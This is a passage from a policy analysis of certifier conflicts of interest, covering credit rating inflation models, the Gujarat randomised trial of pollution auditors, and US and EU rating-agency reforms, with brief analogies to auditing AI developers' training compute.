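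Suppose an agency rates ten deals, of which six are good. Finding out which ones costs $60,000 a deal, or $600,000 in total. If investors know that the agency has checked, a AAA rating is worth $200,000 to the issuer because of what it reveals, plus whatever it saves the buyer in capital. If the agency gives AAA to all ten without checking, each rating is worth only the capital saving. Assume that the agency can collect the full value in fees:

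| Capital saving per AAA deal | Profit from checking and rating six AAA | Profit from rating all ten AAA |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.2m | $1.0m |
| $150,000 | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| $200,000 | $1.8m | $2.0m |

When the capital saving exceeds $150,000, the agency does better by selling the label and skipping the analysis. Investors know this and pay no more than the label is worth to them. The people who lose are those who rely on the capital rules to keep banks safe. Complex assets cost more to analyse, so the agency stops analysing them at a lower capital saving. If checking cost $90,000 a deal, it would stop at a saving of $75,000.

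There is fairly direct evidence that a rating's legal status has value apart from the information the rating provides. In 2003 the SEC added the Canadian agency Dominion to its list of recognised agencies. According to a study that Bolton and colleagues cite, this changed the effect of Dominion's ratings on bond yields only where recognition mattered for regulation, particularly around the line between investment grade and junk. Recognition presumably gave Dominion's analysts no new information about those bonds.

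Cole and Cooley defend issuer payment in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation is enough to make ratings reflect sound assessments, although some distortion remains because an issuer needn't reveal a rating it has bought. They blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than they blame issuer payment. Their result on reputation is hard to reconcile with Mathis and colleagues' result, and the two models rest on different assumptions about what an agency stands to lose.

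Cole and Cooley are right that a rating would keep its legal value if someone other than the issuer paid for it. But when issuers pay, they can directly reward an agency for a generous rating, so the two causes of inflated ratings can reinforce each other.

### Conditions that make inflation likely

Taken together, the models point to six conditions:

1. The client chooses the certifier. If somebody else makes the choice, the certifier can't win future business by pleasing the client, and B falls to zero.
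2. The client can discard an opinion it dislikes. A certifier that gets its full fee only for a favorable finding has a reason to shade, and a client who can choose among honest findings doesn't even need it to.
3. Clients are few and large. Each of them then accounts for a big part of what the certifier could lose by being honest.
4. The object is hard to measure. Honest certifiers disagree more, which gives the client more to choose from, and outsiders find it harder to tell a shaded finding from an ordinary mistake.
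5. Errors surface late, or never. This lowers q, and the people responsible may have collected their bonuses and left by the time anyone finds out.
6. The grade has legal value. The client will then pay for it even if nobody trusts it, so loss of trust costs the certifier less.

Measurement difficulty has the least straightforward effect of these factors. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, more precise analysis makes a lying rating agency easier to catch but also makes its ratings more valuable to trusting investors, so it can increase or reduce lying. Better measurement more clearly reduces shopping, because it brings honest opinions closer together.

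In the model by Mathis and colleagues, ratings are inflated only if the agency knowingly misreports. The same is true in the model by Bolton and colleagues when the issuer has only one agency to go to. Heavier penalties or a better chance of detection would help in both cases. Harris and colleagues describe an agency that may have nothing to misreport, because it has stopped investigating what it rates. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, every agency does its work properly and reports what it finds, so a penalty for lying would not change the bias.

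## A randomised trial of how pollution auditors are chosen and paid

The economic models predict that certifiers will distort their findings less if clients can't choose them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that tested a similar prediction in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The factories wanted low numbers, as an AI developer near a compute threshold might. The economists ran the trial in 2009 and 2010 with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

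### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because the Board's own inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit an audit each year. The auditor spent about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, sampled its air and water emissions, and sent a report to the factory and the Board.

The court's scheme included some sensible safeguards. An audit firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the Board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the study submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them.

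Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Before the trial, auditors and factories told the economists that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The Board thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

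### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system. The other 240 formed the control group and kept hiring their own auditors.

In the treatment group, the economists randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, whatever the report contained.

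Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same points in the factory, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. In the first year, there was no stated penalty for doing badly.

In the second year, the economists tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between an auditor's reading and the back-check by the pollutant's standard deviation, then averaged the results into a score. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000. Because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, consistent bias worsened an auditor's score more than carelessness did.

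Late in 2010, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control factories without warning the auditors, so the economists could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups. The control sample was chosen to favor factories whose auditors also worked in the treatment group, so it may not represent every auditor in the old system.

### Readings just below the limit

The pattern is clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 73% of factories were between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% were above it. The back-checks found 19% of factories in that range and 59% above the limit.

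The back-checks didn't bunch just below the limit, which rules out two explanations other than lying for the bunching in the audit reports. Factories might have cleaned up only as much as the law required, or the regulator might have set the limit to suit them, but in either case the back-checks would have bunched there too.

The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Auditors who took real samples and lowered the bad readings would have had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, so many of the numbers were probably invented. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a reading just under the limit by default was cheaper than measuring.

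This table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison and uses the paper's regression estimates for the last audit season of 2010:

| Readings within the legal limit | Factory chose the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

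False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but some bunching remained. For particulate matter, auditors in the treatment group still reported 39% of factories as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The new system seems to have changed how auditors reported, rather than just attracting more honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, that is about 27 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with back-checks, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

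This trial is much stronger evidence than anything available on credit ratings. S&P's surveillance analysts were also stricter than their colleagues who dealt with bankers, but S&P had not assigned analysts or deals to the two departments at random.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

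Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest factories had made nearly all the cuts, and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. This fits the way the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. A factory at twelve times the limit could therefore greatly reduce its risk of punishment by getting down to four times, and gained much less by going from slightly over the limit to slightly under.

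A few extremely dirty control factories account for much of the average effect. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these factories had long records of violations and their other samples were also very high. Either way, the evidence that reporting improved is stronger than the evidence for how much pollution fell.

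### Which part of the package worked?

Every treatment factory got the whole package, so the trial can't separate the effect of assignment from the effects of the fee, the back-checks or the bonus. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each part separately, and the economists also thought some parts would fail on their own. A factory can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. Back-checks help less if factories can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work.

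The higher fee makes the result harder to apply to other industries. The treatment nearly doubled what auditors earned per audit, and the old price often didn't cover the cost of sampling, so some of the improvement may have come from paying auditors enough to do the job. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the increase still didn't cover the added cost of honest work, since proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the fee rose by only 21,000. But rating agencies weren't short of money for analysis, and S&P chose to understaff.

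The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so the timing gives some indication of its separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment factories fell during 2009, then jumped at the start of 2010 by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and the control group. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus made auditors more accurate.

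That is plausible, but the timing of the bonus wasn't random, and other things changed at the same time. The economists had just shown each auditor a score for the previous year's readings, which might have improved accuracy even without the bonus. They also drew a new allocation of auditors, and the number of audit firms working in the treatment group rose from 18 to 27. The decline during 2009 is also ambiguous, because factories may have been cleaning up, or auditors may have been drifting back to lenient reports after finding that a bad back-check had no consequences for them.

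There is also tentative evidence that back-checking alone improves accuracy. Once the colleges began visiting control factories, auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked became more accurate at those factories, even though the factories still chose and paid them. If this holds up, a credible chance of re-measurement could improve reports even when the client still pays the auditor.

### Laboratory markets and car emissions tests

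Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor more cleanly. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets where they could directly observe auditors compromising their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. This suggests that who selects the auditor matters even if nothing else changes. But investors in a laboratory mostly want the truth, whereas an insurer that holds a bond may prefer a generous rating.

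Car emissions tests provide evidence from a real market. Most American states that require these tests leave them to private garages, and drivers choose where to go. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The number of competitors wasn't randomly assigned, and garages may open where cars are newer or cleaner, which would also raise pass rates. But the loss of failed customers is what one would expect if drivers were shopping for a pass.

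Each driver provides only a tiny part of a garage's income, so a certifier doesn't need a dominant client to become lenient. It may be enough that all its clients want the same result and can easily switch to another certifier. Bennett and colleagues also argue that competition is more likely to encourage misconduct when firms can't compete on price. This is a reason to be wary of copying only the fixed fee from Gujarat. If factories could still choose among auditors who all charged 45,000 rupees, leniency would be one of the few ways left for auditors to compete.

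### Larger and more technical clients

Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, but warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The factories in the trial were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital, and dozens of audit firms served them. Even if auditors were assigned at random, a client the size of a major bank or AI developer could reward a lenient one with consulting work or a job. On the other hand, an auditor that depends on one big client has more to lose by being honest, so taking away the client's choice of auditor might do more good than it did in Gujarat. The trial doesn't show which effect would be larger.

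Random checks also work best with many clients. Checking 20% of readings across hundreds of factories reveals a good deal about each auditor. With five clients each audited once a year, checking 20% means one check a year, so a regulator would probably have to check every audit. Complex clients take longer to understand, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to them for more than a year at a time. This saves effort but gives the auditor and client longer to become friendly.

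The greatest difference between pollution audits and compute audits may be in the back-check. A second team can return to a chimney ten days later and take its own sample with the same standard procedure. A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so a back-checker would have to recount the compute from the developer's records. If the records were false, both counts could be wrong in the same way, much as false loan data misled rating agencies. And if experts can reasonably disagree about what belongs in the total, a gap between the auditor's count and the back-checker's wouldn't show that either was biased.

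### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but they also needed approval from the High Court, which had created the audit system. The court agreed in 2015. Software then began randomly assigning auditors to factories across the state. Factories again paid for their audits, but they paid a fixed price to an auditor they hadn't chosen.

The Board still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial. The Board's officials reviewed the audit reports themselves. So Gujarat adopted a version that the economists had never tested, without the checks that would have shown whether auditors were telling the truth.

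The latest official assessment is CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter from a 2022 report by India's national auditor. It confirms that the Board was still assigning auditors every year, but concludes that the audit scheme was failing in its purpose. The national auditor reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the plant's total air emissions, and the Board hadn't made the reports public. Some of the air readings didn't match the Board's own inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. Emissions vary from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that an auditor lied, and it's hard to tell without back-checks.

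Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but had made no changes as of 2019. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules also provide for audits that a project's owner assigns, and the ministry left fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to a client but don't address the conflict created by the audit fee itself.

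## What the Dodd-Frank Act and the EU regulations changed

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that first rated each structured security. Economists in Gujarat were assigning auditors to factories in a similar way at the time. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, left out the Senate's plan but made many smaller changes to the rating business. The European Union passed three regulations on rating agencies between 2009 and 2013.

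In 2006, Congress had already given the SEC the power to register and oversee rating agencies, but the first registrations came in 2007, when the mortgage boom was nearly over. Kane (2020), an SEC official, said in a speech that a Senate report on Dodd-Frank attributed the agencies' errors to conflicts of interest. Dodd-Frank also addressed several other problems, and some of its most effective provisions did not concern who paid for ratings.

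### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Regulation had made high ratings valuable even to buyers who didn't believe them. Section 939A of the Act required every federal regulator to replace the credit ratings in its rules with another standard of creditworthiness, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. At the end of 2013 the SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for stockbroking firms, which had used them since 1975. It removed them from its main rule for money market funds in 2015.

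Bank regulators replaced the ratings-based capital rule for mortgage securities with a formula. The formula starts from K, the capital a bank would need if it held the loans directly, and adjusts it for W, the share of loans that are seriously late or already in default:

adjusted K = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

It then sets each tranche's capital requirement according to its place in the order of repayment. Suppose a pool of ordinary mortgages, for which K is 4%, is divided into a senior tranche (80% of the pool), a mezzanine tranche (15%) and an equity tranche (5%). If every borrower is paying, a bank needs about $8 of capital for each $100 it holds of the mezzanine tranche. If a fifth of the loans are seriously late, adjusted K rises to 13.2% and the bank needs about $83. The requirement for each $100 of the senior tranche rises from $1.60 to about $2.90.

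An issuer can't shop for a more generous result from a formula. But this formula responds mainly to missed payments, so a pool of badly chosen loans looks much like a good one until the borrowers fall behind. Many of the worst mortgages of 2006 were less than a year old when the agencies began downgrading. An honest analyst could have spotted the careless lending before it affected the formula's result.

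Section 939A didn't apply to insurers, because states regulate them. But after the crisis the state commissioners stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities and hired the asset manager PIMCO to estimate losses on home-loan bonds. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital against such structured securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. Some of the fall was reasonable, since insurers had already written down many of the bonds and had less left to lose, but capital requirements can fall sharply even when they don't depend on issuer-paid ratings.

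For most other bonds, the commissioners still use ratings. In November 2024 their association, the NAIC, acknowledged that its only test for accepting an agency was registration with the SEC, and that this could lead to "blind reliance" on ratings, according to the SEC's annual staff report (2025). The SEC doesn't vouch for the ratings. The law forbids it to regulate their substance or the methods behind them, and its staff tell users to judge the quality of ratings for themselves.

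### Liability that the agencies could decline

Before 2010, a rating agency sued by investors could argue that its rating was an opinion protected by the right to free speech, and investors had trouble showing that the agency had acted dishonestly. Dodd-Frank made it easier to bring a federal fraud claim. Investors could now proceed if they alleged facts suggesting that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed either to investigate the security reasonably or to have a source independent of the issuer verify the information.

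Congress also repealed Rule 436(g), which had exempted rating agencies from liability as experts since the early 1980s. A company that sells securities to the public has to file a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement quotes an expert, such as an accountant, investors can sue the expert over errors in the quoted part without proving intent to deceive. The expert can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably. The repeal put rating agencies in the same position as accountants.

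But a company can quote an expert in this way only with the expert's written consent, and the big agencies refused to give it. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out, but SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose a rating if the sale depended on getting one.

The public market for new asset-backed securities was about to stop. On 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they wouldn't recommend action against it for omitting ratings from its prospectuses. The staff extended this temporary relief indefinitely that November. Investors could still get the ratings elsewhere, so rated deals went ahead without the new liability.

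The penalty failed because the agencies could opt out of it. It would probably have worked differently if Congress had made them liable for any rating used to sell a security, whether or not they agreed to be quoted. But the agencies might then have stopped rating complicated deals, or charged much more for them.

### Examiners, sales staff and large clients

Dodd-Frank created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and required it to examine every registered agency at least once a year. The examiners check whether an agency follows its own methods, manages conflicts of interest and keeps proper records. The act also required agencies to have independent directors, and to review past ratings when an analyst leaves for a company whose securities they helped rate.

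The SEC finished most of the detailed rules in August 2014. One addressed the pressure that Eric Kolchinsky and other former Moody's managers had described. It bars an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helped determine the rating or develop the method behind it also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations. The rule makes it much riskier for a manager to ask analysts why they lost a deal. But the agency's owners and top executives still earn more when it wins more business, and analysts presumably know that.

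Another rule applies when a model plays a substantial part in rating an asset-backed security. If the final rating differs materially from the one the model implied, the agency must record its reasons. If S&P had kept such records before 2008, Griffin and Tang could have checked the reasons for the 12-point adjustments they found. The rule doesn't limit the size of an adjustment, but a committee may be less willing to make one for a weak reason if it has to write that reason down.

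Agencies had also relied on false information about the loans. Under the new rules, an issuer or underwriter that hires an outside firm to check the loans behind a deal must publish the firm's findings before the sale. The firm must also certify its work to any agency rating the deal. This makes it harder to hide unfavorable findings, although the issuer or underwriter still picks and pays the firm.

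An older rule, from 2007, bars an agency from rating securities for a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026 the SEC refused to give Egan-Jones a temporary exemption, which it had sought after a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported that Egan-Jones criticised the decision.

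The 10 percent limit constrains small agencies far more than large ones. S&P's ratings revenue was $3.3 billion in 2023, so a client would have to pay it about $330 million a year to reach the limit. A bank could pay a tenth of that and still be extremely important to the managers who handle its deals. A percentage of the whole agency's revenue is also a poor measure of how much one department depends on one client, which was the more serious kind of dependence in 2006.

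### Showing the deal to agencies nobody hired

The SEC had begun working on a different remedy before Dodd-Frank. For structured securities, Rule 17g-5 was meant to let rating agencies that the issuer hadn't hired see the same information as the agency it had hired. An agency with that access might publish a stricter rating and expose a lenient one.

In June 2008 the SEC proposed to bar agencies from rating an issuer-paid structured deal unless the information behind the rating was disclosed. Commenters raised substantial practical problems, so the SEC proposed a revised version. It adopted the rule in November 2009, and agencies had to comply from June 2010.

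Under the rule, an agency that an issuer hires lists the deal on a password-protected website. The issuer promises in writing that whenever it gives the hired agency information, it will simultaneously post that information on another protected site. Any other registered agency can read this information, but one that opens the information on ten or more deals in a year must rate at least 10% of them. The 10% requirement stops agencies from using the system just to study their competitors.

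Unhired agencies did get access, but they had very little incentive to use it. An agency could spend weeks analysing a CDO, publish a harsh rating and earn nothing from the issuer. It might also annoy a bank that hired it for other deals. Few agencies published full ratings this way.

In 2020, David Jacob, who ran S&P's structured finance department from 2008 to 2012, told a panel advising the SEC that S&P had published commentary on deals it wasn't hired to rate. He said the timing was difficult because the securities went on sale so soon. According to notes by the Structured Finance Association, the speakers confirmed that agencies can come under pressure not to publish certain unsolicited ratings. They also said that unhired agencies often lacked the confidential information they needed. Rule 17g-5 was meant to supply that information, so the files posted under it may not contain everything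 an analyst learns by working with the issuer.

The rule could still help if bankers behave better because another agency might read the file, though that effect would be nearly impossible to measure. But an unsolicited rating is a poor substitute for the back-checks in Gujarat, where someone paid for the second measurement and it went ahead whether or not the first auditor wanted it.

### The Franken amendment

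Senator Al Franken's amendment sought to limit issuers' choice of rating agency, but issuers would still have paid for the ratings. It would have created a Credit Rating Agency Board under the SEC. Investor representatives would have held a majority of the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and an independent member would each have had at least one.

An issuer that wanted an initial rating for a structured security would have applied to the board, which would have assigned a qualified agency. The board could have used a lottery or a rotation, or given more work to agencies with better records, but it couldn't have considered the issuer's preference. The board would have reviewed each agency's performance every year, including how accurate its ratings were compared with other agencies' ratings.

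The issuer would still have paid, and it could have bought more ratings from agencies of its own choice once the assigned agency had rated the deal. Even then, the assigned rating would have remained public. If the assigned agency rated 60% of a deal AAA and the issuer's chosen agency rated 75% of it AAA, investors would have had a reason to ask why.

Assigning agencies to deals would have removed much of the reward for pleasing an issuer. But an agency could still have hoped to win the same bank's optional second ratings or its corporate ratings. A board that weighed accuracy would also have needed years of defaults to tell careful agencies from lucky ones, because CDOs can look sound for a long time.

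When the House and Senate negotiated the final Act, they replaced the amendment with section 939F, which ordered a study. The SEC had to examine whether an assignment system was feasible, how to measure the accuracy of ratings, and how else agencies might be paid to reward accuracy. After the study, it was to set up an assignment system by rule "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which left it free not to set one up. If it did set one up, it had to use the Senate's version unless it found that another system would serve the public better.

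The SEC staff finished the study in December 2012, several months after the statutory deadline. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: an assignment system, changes to the Rule 17g-5 programme, and other ways of paying agencies. They didn't choose among them but recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the findings. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not adopt an assignment rule afterwards.

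The Financial Services Roundtable, which represented large financial companies, opposed the proposed system as costly, imperfect and untested. It told the SEC that every way of paying agencies has unavoidable conflicts of interest, and it preferred to let market participants decide which ratings a security needed. Other critics worried that investors would treat an assigned rating as endorsed by the government, and that agencies with guaranteed work would stop trying to improve.

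The objection about endorsement is quite strong, since Congress was trying to reduce reliance on ratings through the same Act. The one about guaranteed work is weaker, because the board could have rewarded accuracy with more assignments. Issuers' freedom to choose also doesn't seem like a strong incentive for quality, since Moody's own chief credit officer complained in 2007 that quality mattered less than price or service.

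Assigning agencies to rate securities was untested at the time, and it still is. The Gujarat results were published in 2013, after the SEC staff had finished their study, and they concerned a much simpler measurement than a credit rating. In 2020 the panel that heard from Jacob considered asking the SEC to explore an even broader plan, in which a new body would randomly assign at least two agencies to both structured securities and corporate bonds. The SEC hasn't adopted that plan either.

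### The European regulations

The EU had no common system for supervising rating agencies before the crisis. Its 2009 regulation required agencies to register before banks and other financial firms could use their ratings for regulatory purposes. It banned agencies from advising the companies they rated and required agencies to rotate their analysts, with lead analysts leaving a client after four years. Agencies also had to mark the ratings of structured securities to distinguish them from those of ordinary bonds. In 2011, a second regulation gave supervision of the agencies to a new EU body, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can inspect and fine them directly.

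The 2013 regulation went further in regulating how issuers choose agencies. In 2011 the European Commission had proposed requiring most issuers to change agencies regularly, usually after three years. This would have given agencies less to gain from keeping a client happy. But issuers would still have chosen the next agency, and with so few large ones, they might have rotated among the same three. Agencies and issuers also objected that each change would lose the previous agency's knowledge of the client.

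Legislators kept rotation only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other structured securities, such as CDOs made of mortgage tranches. An issuer may use an agency for up to four years for deals based on assets from the same originator, and must then take a break from it. Small agencies are exempt, and the rule does not apply if an issuer has hired at least four agencies that each rate more than a tenth of its outstanding deals. By 2013 hardly anyone was selling new re-securitisations, and EU law has banned most of them since 2019, so the rule now covers almost no deals.

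Issuers of structured securities must also hire at least two agencies, which have to work independently. This rule probably wouldn't have changed much before 2008, because most AAA-rated CDO capital already had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. A second rating is also much less useful when the issuer picks both agencies.

An issuer that plans to use two or more agencies must also consider hiring one with no more than 10% of the market, and document the decision if it doesn't. According to PwC Legal, a 2017 supervisory briefing found that unclear rules had hindered this provision. Issuers didn't know exactly who had to comply or what counted as documenting the decision. Even if the rules were clear, an issuer could still keep its usual agencies as long as it documented the decision.

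The 2013 regulation also created an EU-wide right to sue. An investor can claim damages if an agency broke the regulation intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach affected the rating. National courts decide what "gross negligence" means. The investor must show that it relied on the rating reasonably and with due care when buying, holding or selling the security. An agency can't escape this liability by withholding consent, as it can under the American provision.

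The EU never went as far as the United States in removing ratings from its rules. The 2013 regulation aimed to end automatic reliance on them by 2020 if suitable alternatives existed, but European banks can still use ratings to calculate capital requirements for many bonds and securitisations. Issuers can still choose their rating agency in both places, though the EU restricted that choice slightly.

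### Did the ratings get better?

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared US corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. Agencies gave lower ratings afterwards, but the ratings didn't become more accurate. The agencies issued more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings for companies that didn't default within a year. Bond and share prices also moved less after downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

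The three economists think the agencies were protecting their reputations. If a politician or a court is likely to punish an agency for being too generous but not for being too strict, the agency is safer lowering every rating a little. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect. A regulator that looked only at the average rating would have seen it fall and might have concluded that the reform was working.

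This evidence has important weaknesses, though. The Act applied to all American corporate ratings at once, so the study had no comparable unaffected group. Companies also default less often in a recovery, so more of the cautious ratings turn out to be false warnings. The study allows for the business cycle, but that's difficult to do with one crisis and one recovery. The agencies had also avoided the liability that the repeal of Rule 436(g) would have imposed, and the SEC didn't finish its main rules until 2014. Any change in 2010 must therefore have come largely from what the agencies expected to happen, or from the embarrassment of the crisis.

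A more favorable study of corporate bonds, *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan 2017), found that ratings performed better after the crisis, even though markets seemed to rely on them less. The two studies measure quality differently, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Neither provides much evidence about structured securities, where most of the inflated ratings had been.

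Commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are repaid from loans on offices, shops and other business property, offer a closer test. In July 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary rating of a $1.5 billion deal arranged by Goldman Sachs and Citigroup because of problems with how it had applied its method. Issuers then largely stopped hiring S&P to rate such deals. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) compared S&P's later ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same securities and found that S&P had relaxed its standards relative to theirs. S&P also won back some of the business.

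So within two years of Dodd-Frank, an agency trying to recover from a mistake found that lenient ratings helped it do so. In January 2015, S&P agreed to pay $77 million to the SEC and two states over its commercial mortgage ratings, and to stop rating the main type of commercial mortgage deal for a year. The new supervision didn't prevent the behavior, but the penalty came about three years afterward rather than seven or more, and it included a loss of business as well as a fine.

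New competitors didn't bring stricter standards either. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that agencies entering the market for structured ratings after the crisis gave higher ratings than the established agencies, especially on tranches that pay only interest. Issuers still hired the agencies, which may have discouraged entrants from competing on strictness even though investors were furious with the established agencies.

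### What examiners find now

The SEC's annual examinations give some idea of whether agencies follow the rules, but not of whether their ratings are right. Carrier Management (2013) reported that examiners in 2013 found that one large agency and five smaller ones hadn't followed their own methods, and that four smaller agencies had failed to separate analysis from business.

The examinations that ended in September 2024 found at least one apparent breach at eight of the ten registered agencies. The SEC staff considered three of the problems serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings:

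- At a large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and later dismissed the analyst.
- A medium-sized agency failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower, even though several committees had reviewed the rating.
- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales discussed with an analyst the need to take action on numerous ratings. The agency then called an unscheduled committee meeting. It denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings but agreed that the conversation could look improper.

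Two agencies, one of them large, also failed to record why a rating of an asset-backed security differed from the model's result. In the previous year's examinations, the staff had criticised a small agency for rewarding analysts for speed regardless of quality. The agency dropped that system, but examiners still saw weaknesses a year later.

These were mostly individual lapses, unlike the conduct of 2006, and the agencies had reported some of them to the SEC themselves. But examiners look at a sample of files and can't challenge a method simply because it is too generous. An agency could follow every procedure, keep perfect records and still use an assumption about defaults that suits its clients. Frank Parisi's complaint that S&P was adjusting its subprime numbers to protect market share came from inside the firm, and an insider would probably have to reveal a similar problem today.

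That makes internal messages particularly important. In September 2024 the SEC settled cases against six agencies, including the three largest, for failing to keep electronic communications about ratings. If analysts and managers discuss a rating on their personal phones, future investigators may have far fewer messages to read than the Senate Subcommittee did.

### Market shares after the reforms

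US and EU lawmakers wanted more competition. In the United States, the three largest agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% at the end of 2023. They earned 91.9% of the registered agencies' revenue in 2023. Government bonds make up most of the ratings, and without them the three firms' share falls to about 79%.

The requirement to consider a smaller agency hasn't shifted revenue away from the three largest agencies in Europe, whose combined share has risen. Keogh, an executive at the smaller agency DBRS, cited ESMA's first market-share report, in which Moody's and S&P together had over 70% of revenue in 2012 and Fitch had almost 18%. ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025), based on accounts for 2024, lists S&P at 50.42%, Moody's at 29.63% and Fitch at 11.82%, nearly 92% in total. Each of the other sixteen agencies or groups had less than 2%.

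The totals hide a large change in American mortgage securities. S&P had rated 92% or more of them in many of the years before the crisis. These are the agencies' shares of the dollar value issued in the first half of 2024, alongside their shares of collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made of company loans. Deals with several ratings count more than once:

| Agency | US mortgage-backed securities | US CLOs |
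|---|---|---|
| Fitch | 62.6% | 41.0% |
| DBRS | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| KBRA | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| S&P | 14.8% | 54.4% |
| Moody's | 12.9% | 47.5% |

Fitch still led in rating mortgage securities without a government agency guarantee in the second quarter of 2026, but DBRS and Moody's had gained ground (Bancroft, 2026, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*).

The market may have punished the agencies with the worst records, but S&P and Moody's still lead in CLOs, where investors would presumably also have dropped them if they had lost all faith in them. The newer agencies may also have won mortgage business by rating more leniently, as Flynn and Ghent's results for commercial property suggest. Market shares alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. More competition was a goal of the reforms, but the model by Bolton and colleagues is a reason to worry about it, because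 every extra agency gives the issuer another opinion to choose from.

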